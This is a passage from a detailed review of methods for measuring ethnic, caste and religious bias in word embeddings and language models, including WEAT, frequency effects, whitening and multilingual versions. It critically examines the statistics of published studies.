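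Guo and Caliskan chose attribute words specific to each group from a survey in which people listed stereotypes. The words for African American women include "aggressive", "loud" and "confident", and those for Mexican American women include "maids", "cook" and "feisty". Of 16 such results, 13 were significant and in line with the stereotypes. The effect sizes in ELMo and BERT were well above those in the ethnic tests, and the researchers conclude that people who belong to several minority groups at once face the strongest bias. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, though, because the ethnic tests used general pleasant and unpleasant words instead of words that survey participants had linked to the groups being tested.

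They also wrote a program to find such words in GloVe. For each word, it computes single-word association scores that compare African American women's names with the names of each other group, and it keeps the word if any score passes a threshold. To find stereotypes unique to African American women, it then removes words that are also associated with women or with African Americans in general.

The program classified 81.6% of 98 test words correctly for African American women, and Guo and Caliskan compare this with a random rate of 14.3%. But 14.3% is the share of the test words that are on the group's list (14 of 98). A program that rejected every word would have been right 85.7% of the time, so the accuracy figure is no evidence that the method works.

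### Newer embedding models

In *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo of the University of Victoria in Canada tested five embedding models that companies sell as a service or release for anyone to use. They entered the 100,000 most frequent words from GloVe's vocabulary one at a time and used the single-word score to test whether each word was closer to a list of words for White, Asian or Black people.

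| Model | Closer to White than Black | Closer to White than Asian | Closer to Asian than Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 80.7% | 50.9% | 78.3% |
| Google text-embedding-004 | 82.1% | 32.3% | 90.0% |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 85.4% | 48.7% | 86.8% |
| Microsoft E5-large-v2 | 91.0% | 74.9% | 83.8% |
| BGE-M3 | 95.8% | 51.9% | 92.8% |

Many of the differences were large. In BGE-M3, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, 52,707 words scored at least 0.8 towards the White list, and 134 scored that high towards the Black list.

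These figures don't show that the models link Black people with anything unpleasant, because the lists, which ChatGPT wrote, consist mostly of nationalities. The White list includes "American", "British" and "French", and the Black list includes "Congolese", "Haitian" and "Kenyan". Wild animals were a common theme among words close to the Black list, which presumably reflects writing about African wildlife.

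Word frequency may also explain much of the gap, since the nationalities on the Black list are rarer in English text. In every model, the share of words closer to the White list was higher among the 1,000 most frequent words (88–99%) than among all 100,000. The even split between White and Asian in three of the models fits this explanation too, because "Chinese", "Japanese" and "Indian" are common words.

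Chuthamsatid and colleagues also report that words related to large technology companies have very little association with Black people. In OpenAI's model, 565 of 622 such words (91%) were closer to the White list than to the Black one. But 91% of the model's 10,000 most frequent words were too, so the pattern isn't specific to technology words.

All five models came out before 2025, so the study doesn't cover later ones such as the Qwen and Gemini embedding models. Ono and colleagues published in 2026 but also tested older models. The most relevant were two versions of SimCSE, a 2021 method that uses contrastive training to turn BERT and RoBERTa into sentence embedding models. The RoBERTa version scored 0.86 on the résumé names with 50 attribute words, and 1.07 after the correction for anisotropy. Contrastive training doesn't necessarily remove ethnic associations, but these results don't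 show how strong those associations are in the models people use today.

### Asking chat models to pair words

The companies behind many chat models don't give outsiders access to the models' internal vectors. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, therefore turned the IAT into a prompt. They gave the model a shuffled list of words and told it to write one of two group words, such as "black" or "white", after each. The score is:

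$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(\text{black, negative})}{N(\text{black})}+\frac{N(\text{white, positive})}{N(\text{white})}-1$$

The first fraction is the share of the words paired with "black" that are negative, and the second is the share of those paired with "white" that are positive. The score runs from −1 to 1. If five of the eight words paired with "black" are negative and five of the eight paired with "white" are positive, the score is 5/8 + 5/8 − 1 = 0.25. In one example, GPT-4 paired all eight negative words with "black" and all eight positive words with "white", which gives the maximum score of 1. Yet on an existing benchmark of questions that give too little information to answer, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose between groups 98% of the time.

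Bai and colleagues tested eight chat models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, on 21 stereotypes. Ethnic stereotypes produced the highest scores. The words "black" and "dark" gave the strongest results, African and Arab names gave weaker ones, and Asian and Hispanic names showed no bias. Part of the effect may therefore concern colours, since English uses "black" and "dark" for bad moods and bad news as well as for people.

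The test measures a model's answers, which may not accurately reflect the vectors behind them. The model has to choose one of the two groups, so a slight preference can produce a perfect score if it always gives the likelier answer. It also generates the list one pair at a time, and the first few pairs set a pattern for the rest. A model trained to follow instructions may also treat the prompt as a request for stereotypes. *Could you be wrong* (2025) tried one of the prompts on ChatGPT and followed up with the question in its title, and the reply suggested that ChatGPT had done this. However, a model's account of its own answer is weak evidence of how it produced the answer. Bai and colleagues note that a model with a score of zero might be unable to recognise stereotypes.

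To compare the answers with vectors, they ran an association test on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, using the same prompts as sentence templates. The correlation with GPT-4's scores was 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 for category averages. These vectors come from a separate model, so the comparison can't show how well GPT-4's answers reflect its own vectors.

The pairings also predicted GPT-4's choices in a second task better than the embedding scores did. In this task, GPT-4 decided, for example, which of two people should get which job. A one-point rise in the pairing score multiplied the odds of a choice against the marginalised group by 2.68. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so it made its decision from text that included its word pairs. It was less likely to make biased choices when it judged one person at a time than when it compared two.

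## What can make an association score misleading

The smallest GPT-2 can score 1.24 or 0.23 on the same list of names, depending on how researchers obtain the vectors. Even a score that stays the same across runs may reflect something other than what writers associate with a group. The best-documented cause of this is how often the names occur.

### Name frequency

If WEAT detects prejudice in text, text from more prejudiced places should get higher scores. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. Many areas had too few tweets of their own to train good vectors, so the researchers trained word2vec on a sample from all the areas, then continued training separately on 500,000 tweets from each one. They ran WEAT on each area's vectors, using the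 names and attribute words from Caliskan and colleagues, and compared the scores with that area's IAT results, surveys and segregation figures.

The table shows how strongly the WEAT scores were related to each measure. Asterisks mark significant results. The first row gives simple correlations, and the other rows give standardised coefficients adjusted for other differences between areas.

| Controls | Implicit bias (IAT) | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
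|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Poverty, education, population and region | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

The link with implicit bias looked convincing, but neither it nor the other four links was significant once the researchers controlled for how often Black names occurred relative to white ones (last row). The three negative correlations were already a warning, because they mean that areas with more racial resentment had lower scores for anti-Black bias. The researchers conclude that WEAT was only a noisy measure of how rare Black names were in each area's tweets, which depends largely on how many Black people live there.

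That conclusion is a little too strong. A non-significant 0.06 doesn't prove the true value is zero, and the figure for segregation is the same under all three sets of controls. Name frequency could also be partly a result of prejudice, if people in some areas seldom mention their Black neighbours. Controlling for it would then remove some of the real effect. The study compares areas with each other, so it can't show whether the average score would be zero if all names were equally common. But it shows that a plausible correlation with human prejudice is not enough to validate WEAT.

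Van Loon and colleagues explain that people use positive words more often than negative ones and that embedding programs tend to place common words near each other, so common names end up nearer to positive words. Suppose that frequency alone adds 0.03 to the cosine of any two common words and nothing to other pairs. If the pleasant words are common and the unpleasant ones rare, every common name gets an association of 0.03 and every rare name gets 0. WEAT then finds a gap between a group with common names and a group with rare ones, even if writers use both sets of names in the same way. In this example, the gap disappears if either the two lists of names or the two lists of attribute words are equally common.

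Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, showed that frequency has this effect even in meaningless text. They shuffled all 1.2 billion words of the English Wikipedia, so that each word kept its frequency but lost its real neighbours. Any two words should then have been about equally similar, but common words still had high cosines with each other. This happened with word2vec, GloVe and fastText, under all 78 combinations of training settings.

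The researchers then changed how often "european" appeared in ordinary Wikipedia text, where it originally occurred about 380,000 times and "african" about 230,000 times. By deleting or repeating random sentences, they varied the count for "european" from 10,000 to a million, while the count for "african" hardly changed. The descriptions of Europeans stayed the same on average, but the ethnic bias scores of some 4,600 other words shifted substantially. The effect was strongest in GloVe, where common words moved towards whichever of "european" and "african" was more frequent. When the researchers repeated the experiment with "he" and "she", making "he" rare enough gave "war" and "battle" more female scores than "hostess".

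One way to correct for frequency is to choose word lists with similar average frequencies, or to repeat documents until the frequencies match. Valentini and colleagues warn that matching is difficult when each list has many words. Another is to compute the score directly from counts in the training text. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini and Fernandez Slezak, 2023), a gender score based on PMI showed no clear dependence on frequency, although it leaned slightly male at all frequencies. However, this method requires access to the training text, and PMI is erratic for rare names.

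Someone who uses embeddings to study what Americans wrote about Black people should treat the frequency effect as an error, but in a product the skew can affect results whatever its origin. If a program ranks people by how close their names are to "reliable", people with rare names may rank lower even if nobody wrote anything bad about them. Similarly, Wolfe and colleagues note that when a system uses cosine similarity directly, a skew in the cosines necessarily carries over into its output. The origin still matters for choosing a remedy. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that adding text that mentions African Americans would help GloVe more than deleting hostile text would.

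### Anisotropy and whitening

Anisotropy means that vectors are crowded into a few directions, so even unrelated words have high cosines. It is worst in contextual models. Ono and colleagues took 2,000 random vectors from each of seven models and found that the average cosine between them was 0.059 in word2vec but 0.997 in the smallest GPT-2.

Crowding distorts WEAT when it affects some words more than others, because *d* can turn tiny, meaningless differences into a sizeable score. High cosines alone don't distort it. If crowding added 0.9 to every cosine, the addition would cancel out when WEAT subtracts one average from another. If it shrank all the differences by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation would undo the shrinkage.

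Crowding can also hide associations in GPT-2. Using template sentences, Wolfe and colleagues found average cosines of 0.97 to 0.98 between names and attribute words in the smallest version, where none of the three ethnic tests was significant, and neither was the test of flowers and insects. In the largest version, the average cosines were 0.20 to 0.25, and the scores were 0.91, 0.64 and 0.65 on the ethnic tests and 1.65 on the test of flowers and insects.

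Ono and colleagues propose *whitening* the vectors before running the test:

$$z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

Here *x* is the original vector, *μ* is the average of a large sample of vectors, and Σ is the sample's covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. Subtracting the average removes whatever all the vectors share. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the average vector is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) then rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. Several transformations can do this. The researchers used ZCA whitening, which changes the original vectors least, and estimated *μ* and Σ from up to 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text for each model.

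When the ten original WEAT tests were run on all seven models before and after whitening, 12 of the 70 results lost their significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 that lost it were from ethnic tests. The table gives *d* before and after whitening for all the ethnic tests, with asterisks marking significant results.

| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Original IAT names | Résumé names, 50 attribute words | Résumé names, 16 attribute words |
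|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.95* → 0.24 | 1.32* → 0.81* | 1.32* → 0.81* |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.67* → 0.22 | 1.31* → 0.78* | 1.31* → 0.78* |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.55* → −0.30 | 1.19* → 0.31 | 1.18* → 0.41 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.48* → 0.60* | 0.32 → 0.51 | 0.24 → 0.54 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 1.24* → 0.57* | 0.94* → −0.33 | 0.91* → −0.27 |
| SimCSE (BERT) | 0.386 | 0.50* → 0.32 | 0.21 → 0.43 | 0.22 → 0.46 |
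| SimCSE (RoBERTa) | 0.475 | 0.73* → 0.93* | 0.86* → 1.07* | 0.65* → 1.04* |

None of RoBERTa's three ethnic results gained or lost significance, but only one was significant to begin with. Counting changes in significance also ignores how large the change is. The fall from 0.50 to 0.32 in SimCSE counts as a lost result, while the much larger fall from 1.24 to 0.57 in GPT-2 does not.

The static results should be read with some caution. The GloVe vectors here were trained on 6 billion tokens, while those behind the original 1.41 were trained on 840 billion, so the 0.24 does not correct that figure. Within both GloVe and word2vec, the two résumé tests also have identical scores, before and after whitening, although they should use different attribute words. Caliskan and colleagues got 1.24 and 0.72 for the same two tests on word2vec. Ono and colleagues may have used one attribute list for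 both.

#### Does whitening remove an artefact or a real association?

Ono and colleagues checked whether whitening makes cosines agree better with human judgements of similarity, and for GPT-2 it clearly does. The rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.263 to 0.620 on WordSim-353, a list of word pairs, and from 0.097 to 0.411 on SimLex-999, a stricter list. GPT-2 also showed the expected harmless associations after whitening. For example, its score for instruments and weapons went from −0.87, which is in the wrong direction, to 1.05. The whitened scores are more believable for this model, and two of its three ethnic results were probably artefacts.

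Whitening improved GloVe on both lists too (from 0.477 to 0.586 on WordSim-353), which is some reason to prefer its lower ethnic scores. The case is much weaker for word2vec. Its vectors were hardly crowded before whitening, which made it slightly worse on WordSim-353 and slightly better on SimLex-999, yet its score for the IAT names fell from 0.67 to 0.22. In the RoBERTa version of SimCSE, whitening nearly eliminated the difference between instruments and weapons (from 1.47 to 0.15). That association is surely real, so whitening can remove signal as well as noise.

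The similarity lists also consist mostly of ordinary words, so better agreement on them doesn't prove that a lost association between names and pleasantness was spurious. Ono and colleagues don't know why the ethnic tests lost the most, but word frequency is a plausible reason. Valentini and colleagues found that the two directions in which static vectors vary most are closely tied to word frequency, and whitening shrinks the directions of greatest variation. Nobody has tested this explanation on the name lists.

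Ono and colleagues recommend reporting raw and whitened scores together, which seems right. An ethnic gap that remains after whitening is better supported than one that disappears, but a gap that disappears may still be present for anyone who uses the raw vectors. They didn't test how much the results depend on the sample of text used to estimate *μ* and Σ.

### How WEAT can overstate bias

Cosine similarity can mislead even when the vectors are well spread out. It divides by vector length, which depends on word frequency. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that this division can create a bias that is absent from the counts.

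Suppose a name has the same dot product, 3, with "love" and with "filth". By the measure of co-occurrence that word2vec learns, the name favours neither word. If the name's vector has length 5, and the vectors for "love" and "filth" have lengths 5 and 4 because the words differ in frequency, the cosines are 3/25 = 0.12 and 3/20 = 0.15, so the association is −0.03. A second name of the same length, with a dot product of 1 with both words, has cosines of 0.04 and 0.05 and an association of −0.01. WEAT would count the difference between the two associations as bias, even though neither name favours either word. The effect disappears only if the two attribute words are equally common. Pairs such as "man" and "woman" are close to equally common, but Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not be.

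Their second proof shows that with one word in each list, *d* is always 2 or −2, however small the difference in cosines. They found "door" more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when the attributes were "man" and "woman". The effect size was at its maximum both times, for raw differences of 0.021 and 0.071.

They describe these results as highly significant, with a p-value of 0. But two target words can be split only two ways, so the p-value is 0.5 if ties count, as May and colleagues recommend. The example is a good argument against tiny lists, but it doesn't show that a *d* of 1.41 from 64 names is too high, or by how much.

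As a replacement they propose the *relational inner product association* (RIPA):

$$\beta(w)=w\cdot b$$

The vector *b* has length 1 and points along the main direction in which paired words, such as "man" and "woman", differ. RIPA doesn't divide by the length of *w* or by the spread of the scores, so a small difference stays small. Ethayarajh and colleagues used RIPA and found that word2vec makes most words no more gendered, on average, than they are in the training text, but exaggerates the association for stereotyped words such as "nurse".

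RIPA suits gender better than ethnicity because it needs matched pairs of words, and nothing makes "Emily" the counterpart of "Lakisha" rather than of "Latoya". *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) kept to WEAT because it was the most widely used test, and noted that RIPA still had to be extended to more types of bias and more languages.

### The choice of words

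All these methods start from lists of words, which researchers often call *seeds*. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 such lists from 18 highly cited papers. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research and six borrowed from the social sciences, often without checking that the words suited the new text. Some lists contain prejudices, such as one for "ugliness" that includes "fat", "chubby" and "overweight".

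To test how much the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno took six published lists of female words and measured their similarity to unpleasant words. The results were consistent across lists in vectors trained on reviews of romance novels, but varied widely in vectors trained on reviews of history books and biographies, and about as widely in the Google News vectors. A researcher could have reached quite different conclusions about the history reviews by using a different paper's word list.

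They also measured how well each pair of lists separates the two groups. They found the direction that best captures the difference between the lists, ranked the whole vocabulary along it, and compared the lists' average ranks. The resulting score, called *coherence*, runs from 0 (no separation) to 1. Words for "Asian" and "Caucasian" scored 0.910. Lists of Black and white surnames scored 0.050, the lowest of the examples they give. Both surname lists include Harris and Robinson. Garg and colleagues left Black Americans out because of this kind of overlap.

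### Averages and repeatability

WEAT averages each name's cosines with the attribute words, which discards information about how much those cosines vary. Wolfe and colleagues report that in GloVe, the cosines between European American IAT names and pleasant words have a standard deviation of 0.10, but the averages for pleasant and unpleasant words differ by only 0.03.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, argue that tests on such averages create false confidence. They generated artificial data with no bias and found that the usual methods could easily produce results similar to the published ones. They instead use a Bayesian model to estimate a range of plausible values for each word and group from the individual cosines. They applied it to word lists for religion, gender and race, and to two control lists, one of neutral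 words and one of human traits that aren't stereotypes. The ranges were fairly wide, and stereotypes weren't much closer to the groups they describe than the control words were.

Part of their criticism applies to a different score, which averages a group's distance from every stereotype, including those about other groups. WEAT at least compares two groups, and its p-value is a fair test of whether these particular names differ on these particular attribute words. The p-value becomes misleading when researchers treat it as evidence about pleasantness in general.

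Embedding programs start from random numbers, so scores also vary between training runs. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained word2vec and GloVe 32 times each on three collections of text, changing only the random numbers. Most gender scores were consistent from run to run. In word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, 0.01% of the 10,000 common words they checked had scores that repeated poorly, compared with 0.1% of the full vocabulary. Both shares are tiny, but the difference suggests that rare names need a separate check.

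The choice of formula mattered more. Du and colleagues compared a WEAT-style cosine score, RIPA, and a count of how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male or female. The three correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 across words, so they broadly agree on which words are the most gendered, but their scores for particular words and gender pairs often disagreed.

The study covers only gender and static embeddings. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) reports that gender scores in BERT differ considerably between training runs. This could mean that the tests are unreliable, or that models trained on the same text really learn different biases.

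### What to check before trusting a score

There is no agreed standard for the evidence a bias measure needs, as the researchers behind *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) point out. A careful tester can still run most of these checks in an afternoon, apart from those that require new training:

1. Decide whether the claim is about the text or about the vectors. For a claim about the text, train a second embedding on a shuffled copy. Any gap that remains there can't come from what people wrote.
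2. Count how often each name and attribute word occurs, and match the lists as closely as possible. If the training text isn't public, use a similar collection.
3. Test flowers against insects, and instruments against weapons. If the model fails these, a low ethnic score means little.
4. Calculate the average cosine of random pairs. If it is high, give the raw and whitened scores side by side.
5. Use at least eight words in each list, the minimum that Wolfe and colleagues set, and repeat the test with a different published list.
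6. Report the average cosines and their spread next to *d*, and include neutral words for comparison.
7. Train the embedding several times with different random numbers, and give the range of scores. For a finished model that nobody outside the company can retrain, say that the score describes that one model.

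## Association tests in other languages and for other ethnic divisions

WEAT's lists of names come from American experiments, and a name signals an ethnic group only to people who know the society. "Jamal" suggests a Black man to most American readers. In Arabic it is an ordinary first name and also the word for "beauty", so an Arabic test could measure a pleasant association unrelated to ethnicity. In many other languages, most of the American names are too rare to have a vector.

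The other word lists are also hard to translate. The American psychologists who compiled the flower, insect, instrument and weapon lists chose familiar words with a single meaning, but a correct translation may be rare or ambiguous. In *The (Undesired) Attenuation of Human Biases by Multilinguality*, España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño (2022) found that a Spanish version translated "blade" as "hoja", which also means a sheet of paper, and both "fiddle" and "violin" as "violín". In *Socially Aware Bias Measurements for Hindi Language Representations*, Malik, Dev and colleagues (2022) point out that a Hindi translation may not carry the same sentiment as the English word.

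Careful translation can fix much of this. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis, 2020) avoided the pronoun "zij" in its gender bias test because it means both "she" and "they", and the English methods then worked. But while gender divides people in both Dutch and English-speaking societies, most countries have no close equivalent to the contrast between Black and white Americans. In India, a test has to cover caste (an inherited social rank), religion and region. In much of Europe, it has to compare migrants with the long-settled majority.

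### Multilingual tests without ethnic names

None of the three main multilingual versions of WEAT compares ethnic names outside English.

- **XWEAT.** Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, translated WEAT into German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Croatian and Turkish by machine, and native speakers corrected the results. They dropped the ethnic tests outside English because the other vocabularies lacked most of the names.
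- **CA-WEAT** ("cultural-aware" WEAT). España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño asked volunteers to write new lists using words common in their own culture. They scored 82 sets of lists in nine languages. The lists cover only flowers and insects, and instruments and weapons, because the researchers wanted associations that people everywhere might share.
- **WEATHub.** Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Global Voices, Local Biases*, covered 24 languages, including Arabic, Danish, Telugu and Thai. Native speakers corrected machine translations and added local words, such as "chamomile" to the Danish flowers. The researchers left out the American names as irrelevant elsewhere, but added new tests, including one on immigration.

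Lauscher and Glavaš ran the ethnic tests in English on embeddings that several programs produced from the same Wikipedia text. The table shows *d*, with asterisks marking significant results. CBOW is the version of word2vec that predicts a word from all its neighbours together.

| Test | GloVe | fastText | word2vec (CBOW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IAT names | 1.16* | −0.09 | −0.28 |
| Résumé names, 50 attribute words | 1.36* | −0.17 | −0.35 |
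| Résumé names, 16 attribute words | 1.40* | −0.18 | −0.36 |
| Flowers and insects | 1.41* | 1.67* | 1.20* |

Vectors from all three programs show the difference between flowers and insects, but only GloVe's show an ethnic gap. Lauscher and Glavaš suggest that fastText is less sensitive to co-occurrence because it builds vectors partly from sequences of letters, but this can't explain the CBOW scores, since CBOW doesn't use them. Name frequency may be part of the reason, since Valentini and colleagues found that its effect was strongest in GloVe.

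Changing the training text affected the scores much less than changing the program. GloVe's three ethnic scores were 1.2 to 1.4 on Wikipedia, 1.4 to 1.6 on Common Crawl and 1.1 to 1.2 on tweets. Many studies of other languages use fastText, so a low ethnic score in one of those studies may come from the program rather than the training text.

### Culture, text or word list?

Different scores for two languages may reflect real differences in speakers' attitudes, the training text or the word lists, and XWEAT can't separate these explanations. The average over its six tests was 1.56 for English, 0.92 for German, 0.88 for Turkish and 0.81 for Croatian. Lauscher and Glavaš note that Turkish and Croatian had the smallest Wikipedias, but German had the second largest, so they conclude that German texts are less biased. That conclusion is premature because there was only one translated list per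 category. German scored 1.36 on flowers and insects but 0.05 on a gender test with science and arts words, where the choice of translations could easily matter.

CA-WEAT is a better check because it varies the lists and can hold the amount of text constant. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño trained embeddings on 1.7 billion words of web text in each language. They compared lists by different speakers of the same language, including 24 sets from Italian speakers and 24 from German speakers, and the scores varied widely. In the English embeddings, three of the five native speakers' lists gave scores compatible with no difference between flowers and insects.

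Translated lists tended to give higher scores than native ones, but the difference was not significant. Averaging the native lists brought the languages' scores closer together, so some of the differences in XWEAT probably come from relying on a single list. The frequency of the pleasant and unpleasant words explained about half of the variation in flower scores across the nine original and translated lists, but almost none once the native lists were included.

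WEATHub can't isolate the effect of culture either, because its languages also differ in their word lists and amount of training text. In Korean, human translations gave larger scores than Google Translate on all six of the original tests that WEATHub kept. Mukherjee and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer human translations, but a larger score isn't necessarily more accurate. In German, a gender bias that was significant with Google Translate disappeared with the full human lists.

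The researchers offer a cultural explanation for one result, in which a model trained only on Thai placed insects closer than flowers to pleasant words. They connect this with the use of insects as food in Thailand. Their Thai annotator described eating insects as common but did not link this to liking or disliking them. It is at least as likely that the test failed in this model.

### Multilingual training

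Developers often use one model for many languages, which could weaken the associations specific to each. One way to combine languages is to train separate embeddings and then rotate one set so that translations line up. A rotation leaves the angles within a language unchanged, so it can't alter that language's WEAT score. Lauscher and Glavaš therefore ran the test across languages, for example with German target words and English attribute words. Most of the average scores fell between those of the two languages tested separately.

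España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño didn't find this halfway pattern. When they trained one embedding on text in all nine languages, the scores were mostly lower than in single-language embeddings, though not significantly. The drop was clearer in multilingual contextual models such as XLM-RoBERTa, where many scores were close to zero and some were negative, meaning that insects were closer than flowers to pleasant words. But they entered words without a surrounding sentence, which gives low scores even in English BERT. They also measured how differently each pair of languages arranged its words, but these differences explained only about 10% of the variation in scores.

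Mukherjee and colleagues got mixed results when they compared multilingual models with single-language ones. For the Indian languages, a model trained on twelve of them generally had the lowest bias scores. But DistilmBERT, a compact version of BERT trained on 104 languages, scored as high as the single-language models or higher in most cases. The models also differ in size and training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of multilingual training.

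Multilingual training probably weakens some associations, but it also weakens harmless ones. A low score on a caste or ethnic bias test in a multilingual model therefore needs to be compared with the model's score on the flowers and insects test, just as a low score in GPT-2 does.

### Immigrants in European languages

WEATHub's immigration test compares words for immigrants and non-immigrants with ten disrespectful and ten respectful words. In DistilmBERT, the Spanish and Italian words for immigrants were significantly closer to the disrespectful words. Turkish, Korean, Chinese and several other languages showed the same pattern, but English and Hindi showed the reverse. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that immigrants are more likely to be respected in those two languages.

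DistilmBERT was trained on Wikipedia, where immigrants appear in different kinds of articles than in newspapers, so vectors trained on Spanish or Italian news could give quite different scores. The test also uses general words for immigrants instead of the names of particular groups, so it can't show whether Spanish writers describe Moroccans and Argentinians differently.

### Caste and religion in Hindi

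Malik and colleagues tested whether they could find biases with Hindi-specific words that they would miss with translated words. To test for caste bias, they used surnames typical of upper and lower castes. They took the lower-caste surnames from the government's list of Scheduled Castes, groups that higher castes historically treated as "untouchable". They excluded ambiguous words, such as "kumhar", which can mean either a caste or a potter.

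They ran each test on the same Hindi GloVe vectors with two sets of adjectives. The first was a machine translation of the pleasant and unpleasant words that Caliskan and colleagues used for American names, and the second contained words that Hindi speakers commonly use as praise or criticism. The table shows *d*, and asterisks mark significant results.

| Adjectives compared with | Translated adjectives | Hindi-specific adjectives |
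|---|---|---|
| Upper- and lower-caste names | 0.72* | 1.52* |
| Hindu and Muslim religious terms | 1.05* | 1.28* |
| Hindu and Muslim surnames | 0.93* | 1.55* |
| Urban and rural occupations | −0.08 | 1.58* |

The translated words detected caste and religious bias but not urban–rural bias. Malik and colleagues argue that the higher scores show the value of local lists. Part of the increase may also come from measuring something narrower. The researchers took the caste adjectives partly from research on caste discrimination, so these may describe particular stereotypes, whereas the translated words cover pleasantness in general.

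The scores also aren't comparable with the American ones, because here the adjectives are the target words and the groups are the attributes. For the same reason, the p-value doesn't show whether other caste names would give the same result.

Malik and colleagues tested whether words such as "mosque" were close to the religion they belong to, to see how large a legitimate association would be. The effect size (*d*) was 1.75, not far above the 1.55 for adjectives and surnames. In template sentences, the caste bias was weaker in the contextual model ELMo (0.48) than in GloVe (1.40).

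### Other Indian languages

Kumar, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Casteism in India, But not Racism*, tested how terms for upper and lower castes are associated with pleasant and unpleasant words. The effect size *d* was 1.52 for Hindi fastText vectors, 1.84 for Tamil fastText vectors and 1.08 for Hindi word2vec vectors. On a test with high- and low-paid work, *d* was 0.99 for Hindi fastText but −0.38 for Hindi word2vec.

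These scores are based on very few words, with at most six caste terms on each side. The lists also overlap in meaning, since the lower-caste terms include "untouchables" and the unpleasant words include "oppressed" and "persecuted". An article condemning caste discrimination would use these words together and so raise the score.

The title's claim about racism has much weaker support. Kumar and colleagues ran one test on prejudice against people from north-east India, using two slurs and the words for "Chinese" and "Nepali". The score was −0.36, and they conclude from it that the embeddings are free of racism. Taken literally, a negative score would mean that the slurs have more pleasant associations than the words for other Indians, so the score is better evidence that the test didn't work.

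Mukherjee and colleagues extended the Hindi tests to Bengali, Telugu, Marathi, Punjabi, Urdu and English. Most results were not significant, and some of the significant ones went in the opposite direction. In DistilmBERT, the test with adjectives and religious terms scored 0.97 in Hindi and −1.18 in Bengali. The caste test scored −1.22 in Punjabi and −1.11 in Urdu. The Bengali result may be because most Bengali speakers live in Muslim-majority Bangladesh, but the researchers didn't test this. They call WEAT an inconsistent measure.

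Caste associations also appear in English models. *Cultural Re-contextualization of Fairness Research in Language Technologies in India* (2022) reports that a widely used sentiment classifier, trained on English film reviews, gave more negative scores to sentences with "Muslim" or "Dalit", a term for people from formerly "untouchable" castes. *IndiBias* (Sahoo, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for newer language models, with 800 sentence pairs in Hindi and English that cover caste, religion and region. Most of its comparisons of people who belong to two groups at once showed more bias.

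### Checking synthetic Hindi text

Developers increasingly use language models to write training text for languages with little web text. In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) describe a collection of such text that the Indian company Krutrim built, with 540 billion tokens in ten Indian languages. To check the text for bias, they trained fastText on it and ran WEAT with hand-picked lists of 18 to 20 words for caste, religion, race, gender and region. For Hindi, they tested a million samples of each style of text.

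Caste scores ranged from 0.56 to 1.09 and were highest in text the models wrote in the voice of an invented person. The religion scores were 1.30 in textbook-style text and 1.73 in how-to guides. Race scores were above 1.0 in most styles, which is hard to reconcile with Kumar and colleagues' conclusion, although the texts and word lists differ. Regional bias was weaker, and it was reversed in translated text.

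Manoj and colleagues report that their process reduces bias. The religion score fell from 1.43 in the source web pages to 1.14 in the Hindi textbook-style text that the models generated from them. In a separate trial, the researchers replaced about 20 stereotyped passages per term with passages that reversed the stereotype, and the score fell from 1.34 to 1.29.

Neither result is convincing. The paper gives the religion score for generated textbook-style text as 1.30, 1.34 and 1.14 in different places, presumably because the samples differ. These scores vary by 0.20, which is four times the 0.05 drop in the trial and two thirds of the drop from web pages to generated text.

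### Languages and groups still missing

For *A systematic review of bias detection methods for non-English word embeddings*, Puttick, Ikae and colleagues (2025) searched for studies in 51 official languages of Europe and found 32 studies that met their criteria. German appears in 16 of them, Spanish in 15 and French in 10, but Dutch, Polish, Romanian and Finnish appear in only one each. Czech, Hungarian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian appear in none and have no scores from the three multilingual tests. The review is incomplete, since its counts omit Catalan and Greek, which CA-WEAT and WEATHub cover.

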